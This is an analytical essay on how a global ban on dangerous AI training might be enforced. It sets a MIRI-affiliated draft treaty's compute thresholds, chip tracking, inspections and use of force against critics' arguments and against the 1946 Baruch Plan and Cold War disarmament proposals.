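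The host country would also have had leverage over the Authority. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend its plants by force against the country around them, and described any United Nations guard as little more than a token. They planned to spread the plants across several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have their own. A country facing an energy blockade could have taken over the local plant, but doing so would have triggered the warning that the system was designed to give. This possibility limits the Authority's leverage without removing it. It also shows how much the plan depended on premise 3, because someone other than the Authority would have had to act on the warning.

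## What it would take to enforce a ban on dangerous AI training

The most detailed plan for banning dangerous AI comes from Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. It would leave AI chips with their present owners and monitor how the owners use them. The planners of 1946 rejected this approach for atomic energy because they doubted that inspectors could police a lawful industry whose equipment could also make bombs. They wanted an international authority to own that equipment. The researchers' draft treaty has fifteen articles, most with a commentary, and an appendix on finding chips. It is specific enough to show who would hold each power and why the ban might need more surveillance over time.

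### Limits on training and on chips

Training an AI model means running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it performs well. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the draft, governments would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require permission and observation, and anyone could train freely below 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Many of those are public, so nobody could stop people from running them, but governments could still stop large modifications.

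The limit on training computation is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a limit that they thought was safe with the methods of 2025, with some margin, and they describe all their figures as guesses. They kept the same thresholds in the shorter version that they presented at a conference in 2026.

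Nobody can see from outside a building how many operations its chips have performed, so enforcers would start with the chips themselves. Any linked set of chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone who kept to the chip limit could do small-scale training unseen but would need a long time to break the ban.

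This brings back part of the 1946 idea that an operation should be illegal in itself, without proof of its purpose. An undeclared cluster of 20 H100s would be a violation whatever its owner used it for. The treaty would also presume that anyone who trained above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

Even in a declared facility, it is hard to tell what the chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Inspectors would at first be there in person. They would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between the chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needs much more bandwidth than running a finished model. If they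 still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Scher and colleagues point out that some industries already have permanent inspectors. The American nuclear regulator keeps two at every commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site. Neither group of inspectors could govern a country. Some of the devices in the draft treaty would give their holder more leverage. One option is a remote switch that the treaty's governing council could use to disable chips whose use it could not verify. A country that ran its hospitals and banks on those chips would have some reason to fear the switch, much as a country dependent on atomic power would have feared losing its fuel under the 1946 plan.

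### Who would hold each power

Signatory states would form a coalition. Its governing body, the Executive Council, would at first have two members, the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, set technical rules and coordinate inspections. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for four years and could recall them at any time. The Technical Body would have inspectors and lawyers but no police or troops.

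| Power | Who would hold it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training limits, the chip limit or the list of restricted research | The Technical Body; in an emergency the Director-General alone, for 30 days | Either Council member |
| Permitting a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Either side's inspectors |
| Finding chips and punishing illegal research within a country | That country's police, regulators and courts | Its own government, though other states would check the results |
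| Ordering a surprise inspection of a suspected site | The Executive Council | Either Council member |
| Imposing sanctions | Individual states, at the Council's call | Each state, for its own sanctions |
| Sabotaging or bombing an illegal project | Any member state with credible evidence | Nobody in advance; the Council would review the action afterwards |
| Amending the treaty | The Executive Council | Either Council member |

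The power to amend is the most far-reaching. An amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed to it, without ratification by any other state. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt their recommendations. Because the Council could define the limits of its own authority, it would come close to meeting Herbert Briggs's test of a world state for every country except the two with vetoes.

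Withdrawing from the treaty would do little to free a state from enforcement either. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but in those months it would have to destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over. Afterwards it would remain open to attack if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they could find in earlier treaties, and include them because they think a single successful project anywhere would endanger everybody.

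They defend the two-member Council on the grounds that it reflects who matters in AI, and they expect it to grow. They also argue that a body with few vetoes can change the rules quickly. The draft centralises little apart from these decisions, and it creates no new force. But it would give two governments that already have great coercive power a legal basis for using it against everyone else on this subject. Whether that amounts to the general coercive power that a global ban is claimed to require depends mostly on what the two could already do to other countries without a treaty.

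### Finding the chips

Each government would begin by ordering owners to report their clusters. It would check the reports against sales records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and interview the technicians who build and run data centres. Foreign intelligence agencies would look for what the government had missed or hidden. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Inspectors would also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, whose power lines look like those of data centres from space, to make sure nobody had converted them.

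Under the appendix's timetable, authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding those with 16 to 100 would take until the second year. The treaty text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit. The drafters suggest elsewhere that a staged deadline might be more realistic, although it would give states more time to hide chips.

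Finding the smallest clusters would take ordinary detective work. Police would pose as buyers or sellers of chips, infiltrate smuggling networks and watch the repair trade. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Governments would also offer to buy chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored building and use them remotely. Enforcing a limit of 10,000 chips would take little more than satellites and paperwork, but enforcing a limit of 16 would take informers. The drafters concede that they may have to lower the limit from 16 to eight.

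New chips are easier to track. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility. Members could sell AI chips to outsiders only with special authorisation, which the treaty would deny by default, and the Council could cap yearly production. China's growing domestic chip industry complicates this, as the drafters admit, but China would be in the coalition.

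### From suspicion to force

Scher and colleagues borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that suspected a hidden site could present its evidence to the Executive Council and ask for an inspection. If the Council agreed, the host country would have 24 hours to admit a team whose members both sides had approved. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

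The Council has only two members, China and the United States, and must agree by consensus. The draft doesn't require a member to abstain when it is itself under suspicion, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Every other country could face inspectors within a day once the two agreed. The draft's strictest inspection power is therefore weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

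Scher and colleagues rely on other methods between those two. Each would run its own verification programme with its own spies and satellites, and neither could interfere with the other's satellites or hide sites from them. The Technical Body would have to share everything it learned with both. People who exposed a secret project would get asylum for themselves and their families, and contracts forbidding them to speak would be void. If one side still vetoed an inspection, the other would probably treat the veto as evidence of a violation.

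Once a state raised a formal concern, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on a project, the seizure of its chips and military strikes. Except in an emergency, states would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before taking Protective Actions.

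Any member with credible evidence could act on its own against members and non-members, without waiting for the Council's recommendation. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the consensus rule applied to that review too, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

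States have done all of this without such a treaty. The drafters cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They note that such precedents show only that an action is possible, not that it would be effective. They argue for writing force into the treaty on the grounds that a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and that written conditions may restrain states that would otherwise set their own.

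### Why the chip limit shrinks

The limit of 16 chips works only while training a dangerous model takes a great deal of computation. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the chip limit would also have to fall to a third each year for a would-be violator to still need two years to get the same result.

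| Years after the ban | FLOP for the result that first took 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s | Chip limit that preserves the two-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days | 0.6 |

After a little more than four years, the same result would need fewer than 10²² operations, and the treaty would no longer require permission for it. The authorities could lower the thresholds, but by then they would be regulating machines that ordinary people own. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would certainly not be morally desirable.

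The rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated a halving time of about eight months but could not rule out anything from five months to fourteen. Over three years, that range would bring the 16-chip limit down to between 0.1 and 2.7 chips. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving on its own, which would have cut a limit of 16 chips to about two.

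The table may also be too pessimistic. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the drafters set their ceiling low on purpose. If models became dangerous only at 10²⁶ FLOP with 2025 methods, the threefold trend would take about four years to lower that threshold to 10²⁴. But some of that margin is already gone. On the same trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of 2026 would match one of about 4 × 10²⁴ in August 2025, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used.

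A halt to large training runs would probably slow the research as well, since researchers test new algorithms on large numbers of chips, but it would have to slow a lot. To keep the limit from falling below one chip within ten years, algorithmic progress could not exceed a factor of about 1.3 a year (16^(1/10)), or about 1.15 for twenty years. Scher and colleagues want a treaty that can last for decades if necessary. Chip controls alone will not be enough for that, so they also restrict research, which they say is normally a bad idea.

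### Watching the researchers

The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The Technical Body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden research. Researchers could still build AI for particular uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

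Each country would have an agency to tell researchers what is prohibited and to punish violations. To check on one another, the United States and China would interview researchers in other countries, sometimes with an official of the home government present. They would monitor the employment of people who had worked on restricted topics and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, because an unfamiliar method in the code would be a sign of forbidden research.

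How intrusive enforcement would be depends on how many people governments would have to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The most relevant hardware companies have around a million employees, and several million to tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments already track groups the size of the company researchers or the conference attendees, such as scientists with access to nuclear secrets. Interviewing everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI about their work would mean monitoring much of the educated public.

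The drafters count on most researchers wanting to obey the law and keep their jobs. They suggest governments could start with research funding and publication, and think steps that make dangerous work socially unacceptable would probably have an effect. They also mention gentler precedents. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and in 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed among themselves to avoid certain genetic experiments.

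A harsher precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Under it, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

A ban may fail even if most researchers obey it. A project with thousands of chips and a large staff would probably leak, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people with common hardware might develop a different kind of machine intelligence. Chip controls and research controls therefore depend on each other. While training needs thousands of chips, people without them can do little with a clever idea, and the authorities can concentrate on a few thousand specialists. If researchers keep finding such ideas anyway, training will need fewer chips, more people will be able to act on the ideas, and the authorities will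 have to watch a larger group. The ban would then start to resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, in which anyone could make the weapon from common materials.

### The critics' case

Matthew Barnett starts from much the same facts in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. On one estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough to train an AI of human ability. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, ordinary progress might undo the increase within a decade. Better algorithms would lower the cost of training even faster, and they often come from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett concludes that preventing these improvements would take an unprecedented global monitoring system and a police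 force that suppresses what people normally regard as free speech.

He doubts that governments would cooperate for long, because they cannot even get rid of tax havens. Almost every government would gain from a common minimum tax on capital, yet any country that undercuts the others attracts their money. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. The other states might have to go to war to force unwilling countries to join. He also fears that the harm would outlast the ban, and points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

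The drafters think a country that broke the ban would probably die with everyone else, whereas the comparison with tax havens assumes it would benefit. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, shows how much this matters in a 2026 essay in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Suppose a government expects a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the rival races, racing may be the better choice. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the government might well decide that the benefits of winning don't justify that.

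Two governments with beliefs like these could keep an agreement without an outside enforcer. But Carlsmith adds that one government with different beliefs could ruin it. A leader who considers the danger imaginary will see roughly what Matthew Barnett sees, which is great wealth that other countries have passed up. How much force a ban needs therefore depends a good deal on how many governments are unconvinced and how many chips they have.

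In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) doubts that anyone could establish a global pause that achieves what its advocates want. Even if somebody did, she thinks the governance needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter defending this position estimated a roughly 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if the efforts worked, against a 1 to 2 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. On those figures, a successful pause would do far more expected harm than good. Scher and colleagues use a 10 per cent risk from AI for the sake of argument. Even if a pause removed all of that risk, a 35 per cent chance of tyranny would outweigh the benefit unless tyranny were less than about 0.29 times as bad as extinction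 (10 ÷ 35).

Another participant asked whether "worked" meant a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections by several parties. The defender replied that an ordinary treaty was possible, but that a pause would very likely need global governance, and that most of the danger came from that. The estimate therefore rests on something close to the necessity claim and cannot be evidence for it. If an ordinary treaty were enough and carried, for example, a 3 per cent risk of tyranny, the same comparison with a 10 per cent risk from AI would favour the ban.

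Robin Hanson's worry that the scope of regulation keeps growing fits this draft better than either of those arguments. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refinement so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers and image recognition. They do not want a narrow definition, because researchers would move to methods it did not mention. The Technical Body could therefore redraw the boundaries of restricted research as the field changed, and might extend them to brain-inspired designs or genetic algorithms. Even if each extension were reasonable, after twenty years the treaty might cover much more of computer science than its signatories intended.

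The Council could veto such changes, and Scher and colleagues mention the danger of "overzealous actors" who impose pointless restrictions. But the veto protects the countries that hold it, the United States and China. A broader definition of forbidden research would often suit both, since it would also hold back competitors in smaller countries.

### The drafters' reply

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including the centralised chips, the monitored training runs and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. Without a ban, they expect a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If someone made such a system obedient, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They argue that a ban would prevent this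 and give the world time to build institutions. They also say governments could limit abuse by sharing control among several states, defining the new powers narrowly and requiring transparency.

This reply works better against opponents who share Belrose's confidence about controlling AI, because they have more reason to worry about who will own it. The easier it is to make a superintelligence obey, the more likely its owners are to gain unrivalled power, unless several competitors build one at about the same time. The drafters do not expect anyone to control the first superintelligence, so on their view the main danger of a race is extinction rather than dictatorship.

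The reply also doesn't show that the enforcers would keep to their task. It argues only that, of two concentrations of power, the one with more people in it is better. A critic can accept this and still expect the treaty's enforcement system to grow beyond its purpose. Carlsmith warns people who support a ban for safety reasons not to assume that it also helps with the concentration of power. He expects the international apparatus to be more elaborate and intrusive than existing export controls or weapons inspections, because it would have to overcome much stronger commercial and military incentives, and he thinks the risk of abuse would be new as a result.

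### A few years or several decades

Carlsmith distinguishes between the draft's chip controls and its research restrictions more sharply than either side does. He thinks a large coalition could use chip controls to be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI "at least for a few years", and possibly much longer. He calls the mechanisms this would require "already at-least-somewhat scary". He calls the surveillance a government would need to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret algorithmic research "extremely scary".

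His reason is that a rogue project could catch up with a leading developer that stands still. If algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects a ban to slow algorithmic progress, though AI systems that do research themselves could speed it up. Tightening the limits on chips over the years could offset some of it.

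Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a single country could enforce a ban within its borders, because governments already ban some kinds of biological and chemical weapons research, and a sincere effort to enforce such a law usually deters most people. It is harder for a government to make sure that a rival is not secretly sponsoring the research. The rival could stop building new data centres, let satellites confirm it, and still keep a team of mathematicians at work. If each side expects the other to do this, both may carry on in secret even though both would prefer to stop. Carlsmith considers this problem a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause of several decades.

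He largely agrees with Matthew Barnett on the facts, though he is much more favourable to a pause. Both think that chip controls become less effective over time and that the surveillance needed to replace them would be frightening. The draft suggests that the claim that enforcement requires general coercive power is too strong for a ban of a few years, since existing states could enforce one with inspectors, export controls and the forces they already have. The claim is much more plausible for a ban of several decades, unless research slows on its own once the money and chips are gone.

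A short ban raises the question of who decides when to end it. Carlsmith wants a pause to leave room for safety research and for approving the next step once it is safe enough. Within one country, this need not concentrate much power, just as the American aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any. Rival countries, however, have no neutral inspector. An American company that wanted approval would have to show its methods to a body with Chinese staff, and the US government would assume that the Chinese government got them almost immediately. The rivals could share everything or merge their work into a single project, but a single project would put the most powerful AI under one authority. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the ban open, though they mention a globally monitored development project as one possibility.

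The drafters estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that abandoned the ban might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others more time to stop it. They kept the chips because people benefit from the AI that runs on them. The consultants faced the same tradeoff in 1946 and made the opposite choice, preferring a smaller lawful industry to a larger inspectorate.

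Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the spread of hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could make restraint harder or impossible by the time governments want it. He thinks governments may not be able to tell when they have passed the point of no return, and recommends acting early, with measures that cost relatively little now. Barnett and Aaron Scher had already argued in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that research should concentrate on making sure humanity can halt dangerous AI if the political will appears. Scher and colleagues' list of early measures includes tracking chips, keeping chip manufacture in a few countries and not building secret data centres.

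The release of a dangerous model would change the problem most, because limits on training do nothing about a model that already exists, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could run it. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough for this to matter much, so they designed their treaty around training. They warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could do much of the work of AI research, enforcers would also have to control what people do with AI, which would be more invasive. Inspectors would then need to know what users were asking their models to do, which is much closer to reading people's correspondence than to counting chips.

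## Whether the enforcer must be stronger than every state

Inspectors can find a hidden bomb plant or an undeclared cluster of chips, but they cannot make a government give it up. According to premise 3, someone must be able to stop a violator that refuses to comply, and when the violator is a state, this seems to require superior force. The hardest case is a *breakout*, in which a state openly abandons the ban and races to build what it prohibits. A breakout is easy to detect, and the outcome depends on whether anyone can act in time.

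### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Bernard Baruch wanted punishments that no government could escape. When he presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, he added a list of crimes to the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals. The crimes included possessing a bomb, separating bomb material illegally, seizing one of the international Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. He asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible".

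The UN Charter lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block enforcement, so each of them could have vetoed its own punishment. Baruch asked them to give up the veto on this subject alone, because he thought a breakout would leave no time for long debate. In 1946 another country might have needed several years to make a bomb from nothing. Once the Authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. If the other governments took six months to agree on a response and seven to mobilise, they would be a month too late, however strong they were.

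Removing the veto would have shortened the debate, but it would not have provided more troops, because Baruch proposed no world army. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Commission's final report also mentioned that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which states can exercise without a vote. Either way, the other members would have had to do the fighting. Their forces might have been enough against a small country. The plan would have made a world war against the Soviet Union or the United States lawful, but it would not have given the other members the means to win it.

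The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a secret memorandum in January 1946 that no inspection system could be fully effective in a world of sovereign states, and that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They therefore considered sanctions just as vital as inspection. Because of the veto, the other states would have to agree on sanctions among themselves, and by then the United Nations would have broken down. The Chiefs called a world state the final solution, but it seemed unattainable for the time being.

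In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig cites the 99 per cent remark as evidence that neither side would disarm for good under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. The memorandum as a whole supports this less clearly. As an interim measure, the Chiefs favoured an agreement that all other states would treat a violation as an act of war, which they thought might be easier to arrange than inspection. They admitted that carrying out the threat would probably mean atomic war, and they advised the United States not to destroy its own bombs. So they considered enforcement by many armies dangerous and uncertain, but still vital.

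American officials mainly feared secret cheating. By early 1946 they knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project, and Craig thinks no American president would have handed over the bomb at the risk of discovering later that the Soviet Union had built its own. Soviet leaders mainly feared who would run the system. Only the United States could have supplied most of the inspectors and the forces to invade a violator, so Stalin saw international control as American control. The Americans also knew that the Soviet Union already had a bomb project, so if it had signed the Baruch Plan, it could have faced punishment at once, with no veto to block it.

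Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counter-proposal, a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. In November Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 30 December the Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) cabled home that Gromyko had said the veto proposals amounted to revising the Charter. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb in any case.

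Both governments chose a certain arms race over a ban that might fail. That makes sense only if each trusted its own arsenal more than any guarantee. The episode is therefore better evidence of what great powers will agree to than of how much force an agreed ban would need. The two are connected, since a ban that the great powers reject will not be worldwide, but a change in what they fear could change what they will agree to without changing how much force the ban would need.

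### A force that no state could challenge

In 1960 the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, proposed pairing general disarmament with a growing world military force. The Department of State's *Freedom from War* (1961) turned this into a three-stage programme. In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would each cut their forces to 2.1 million men and stop producing nuclear material for weapons, while a new International Disarmament Organization checked compliance. In the second, states would create a permanent UN Peace Force and strengthen it as they reduced their own armies. In the third, they would disarm until they had only the forces and non-nuclear arms needed for internal order and "no state would have the military power to challenge" the Peace Force.

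Lincoln Bloomfield called this policy limited world government and suspected that its sponsors had not fully understood its implications. His *Foreword* lists questions they had at first left unanswered, including who would command the force and where it would be stationed.

A force that no single state could challenge might still be weaker than several states together. If ten large countries each kept 200,000 lightly armed troops for internal order, a world force of 300,000 would outnumber any one of them, but not any two together. If one country then broke out and equipped another 50,000 troops a month, it would match the force after two months. To stay ahead for a year, the force would need 800,000 troops from the start, and five countries would have to combine to outnumber it. These figures are invented, and headcount is a crude measure of strength, but a force large enough to have more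 time to respond to a breakout is also harder for its member states to resist.

The force would also need supplies. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), part of a study for the American disarmament agency, rejects letting states keep control of their arms factories and patents as agents of the world body, because a state could then cripple the force by withholding supplies. On this argument, a force with superior troops would also need authority over industry. The argument is strongest where one country is the only supplier of something essential. A force with several suppliers could keep operating if it lost one, and it could also stockpile spare parts.

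The 1962 version of the American plan would also have required states to give notice of major movements by their internal security forces, and would have posted observers at ports, railway centres and main roads. This is reasonable if a large police force could become the core of a new army, but it means that a ban on armies also involves supervising the police.

Hans Morgenthau told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective overall disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government". As Craig explains the argument, every government knows that the others can hide weapons, so none will disarm completely unless somebody can verify that the rest have disarmed and force those that have not to do so. Anyone able to do this to every state would in effect be a world government.

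Morgenthau also doubted that rival states would create such a force. In 1963 he contributed an article on the political conditions for an international police force to the journal issue that Bloomfield edited. He had already argued in the 1960 edition of his textbook *Politics Among Nations* that countries compete in arms because they compete for power, so they must settle the contest for power before they can disarm. A police force cannot settle it for them. If he was right, the superpowers would agree to a world force only once they had much less to fear from each other. They might still want one then, in case the settlement broke down, but nobody could use the force to end the rivalry that made disarmament urgent.

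The American programme tried to avoid this problem by moving in stages, each to begin only after inspectors had verified the last. Stages build confidence early on, when a state that finds the others cheating can still rearm from a strong position. They help less when the Peace Force is about to overtake the largest national army. Until that point, a superpower can halt the process by refusing to continue, but afterwards it can only hope that the force's commanders will treat it fairly. A cautious government might therefore cooperate for years and stop just before the force overtakes its army.

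### How the force would stop a large country

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, asked how a world force would deal with large industrial countries that had given up their nuclear weapons. In *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963), he warned readers not to expect an ideal strategy, since finding one for the existing powers was hard enough. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* reports that he concluded the force would need a strategy unless it was purely ceremonial, and that choosing this strategy would become a central issue in world politics. He also suggested stationing the force inside the larger industrial countries.

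Needing a strategy is awkward for a body that is supposed to be neutral, because somebody has to decide in advance which factories the force would seize, which ports it would close and which members' troops it would trust to do it. Schelling observed that political sensitivity seriously restricted NATO's ability to plan for some contingencies. Planning would be harder still for a world force, because every possible target would be one of its own members, and officers from that country might well be helping to write the plan.

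Troops based inside an industrial country could occupy a nearby arms factory within hours. Other planners preferred bases on easily defended islands and peninsulas, which would be safer from capture but further from most of the places where a breakout could happen. A large host country could surround a base and cut off its power. The base would then serve mainly as an alarm, like the plants of the 1946 Authority, and a stronger force would have to rescue it.

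Nuclear weapons might seem to make up for an enforcer's small numbers. The Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) records that Baruch's team discussed this with American generals and admirals on 22 August 1946. John Hancock thought the problem would seem easier if no bombs existed, but asked how anyone would deal with a violator. General Lemnitzer feared that if the international body had no bombs, countries would have more reason to build and use them. Admiral Turner said existing bombs would allow quicker and more effective reprisals. Another participant pointed out that they would also shorten the warning time. If governments had destroyed every bomb, a violator would have to make new ones, which would give the others longer to notice.

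The participants disagreed about who should hold the bombs. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the United Nations. Ferdinand Eberstadt, another member of the team, doubted that other countries would accept this. He suggested that the bombs might pass from American trusteeship to a UN force, which might eventually destroy them. General Cabell raised the possibility of dividing the components among several powers so that no country could use the bombs alone. Others objected that this would sacrifice the speed that was the point of keeping bombs, and that a great power might still veto their use.

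The Joint Chiefs had already found the same difficulty with a pool of bombs under the Security Council. The Council had no territory, so the bombs would have to be kept in some country, which might seize them. Dividing them among several countries would give each one a weapon ready for a surprise attack. The question was still open in 1961, when *Freedom from War* proposed taking nuclear weapons away from states but, in its list of objectives, made an exception for any arms the Peace Force required.

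A nuclear force would hold general coercive power, since whoever can destroy a capital can make demands about anything. But the threat might not work for its intended purpose. A government that has built one secret plant may doubt that a world body would kill hundreds of thousands of people in response, especially if most of them knew nothing about the plant. The force would probably still need conventional troops or bombers for smaller violations.

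Baruch mentioned a more precise punishment, putting individuals on trial, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. Threatening to prosecute ministers and engineers would not require killing civilians, and it might frighten the people who make the decisions. But the Nuremberg defendants were in custody because the Allies had already conquered Germany. To arrest the leaders of an undefeated great power, someone would first have to defeat it or persuade its own police to act.

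### Whether the violator would still be armed

Under *Freedom from War*, every country would already have dismantled its army, so the world police force would have faced a government with only police, some hidden weapons and whatever it could build in a hurry. Because it would not have had to defeat a superpower at full strength, the force could have been much smaller than the American army of 1961 and still outmatched every country.

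But this answer depends on a very wide ban. *Freedom from War* would have forbidden nearly all military power and called for countries to settle all their disputes by agreed principles. Under a ban on nuclear weapons alone, states would keep their tanks, aircraft and warships. A central force that had to defeat the country with the largest conventional army would need a larger army or nuclear weapons. A narrower mandate therefore leaves violators better armed, so an enforcer that must overpower them needs more force. A single-purpose authority is the extreme case because it would disarm its members of only one thing.

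That conclusion assumes that the enforcer must defeat the violator, but delaying the violator may sometimes be enough. If a strike on an enrichment plant sets a government back three years, and others can repeat the strike, the government may never get a bomb, even if nobody occupies its territory or replaces its leaders. If Baruch was right to presume that no country would start a war with only one bomb, enforcers might also have until the violator had a small arsenal.

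Enforcers would rely on estimates that can be badly wrong. In January 1946 the Joint Chiefs thought that a great power starting from scratch would need 15 to 20 years to make atomic explosives, or five to seven if it had outside help with equipment. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin launched a crash programme. Spies helped the Soviet Union, but a plan that depends on delay still needs a wide margin for error.

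Delaying a violator takes less force than conquering it only if the violator cannot hit back hard. The United States and Israel could bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 because they were much stronger than Iran. A strike on a similar plant in Russia or China might do as much damage, but it could start a war that the attackers were unwilling to fight. Against such a country, enforcers have to rely more on threats, including the threat that other states would rearm if it rearmed.

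A force capable only of delay would still have some general coercive power, because bombers that can reach a reactor can also reach a dam. It could not run a country's courts or collect its taxes, but that limit might do little to reassure a small country with no air defences.

### Which bans need superior force

Nuclear abolition is the hardest case, because some of the states it would bind already have the weapons. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) argues that nobody can force these states to disarm, and that they will keep their arsenals until they see more security and political benefit in giving them up. A central force could become stronger than these states only after they had agreed to disarm, and its task would then be to stop them from going back on that agreement.

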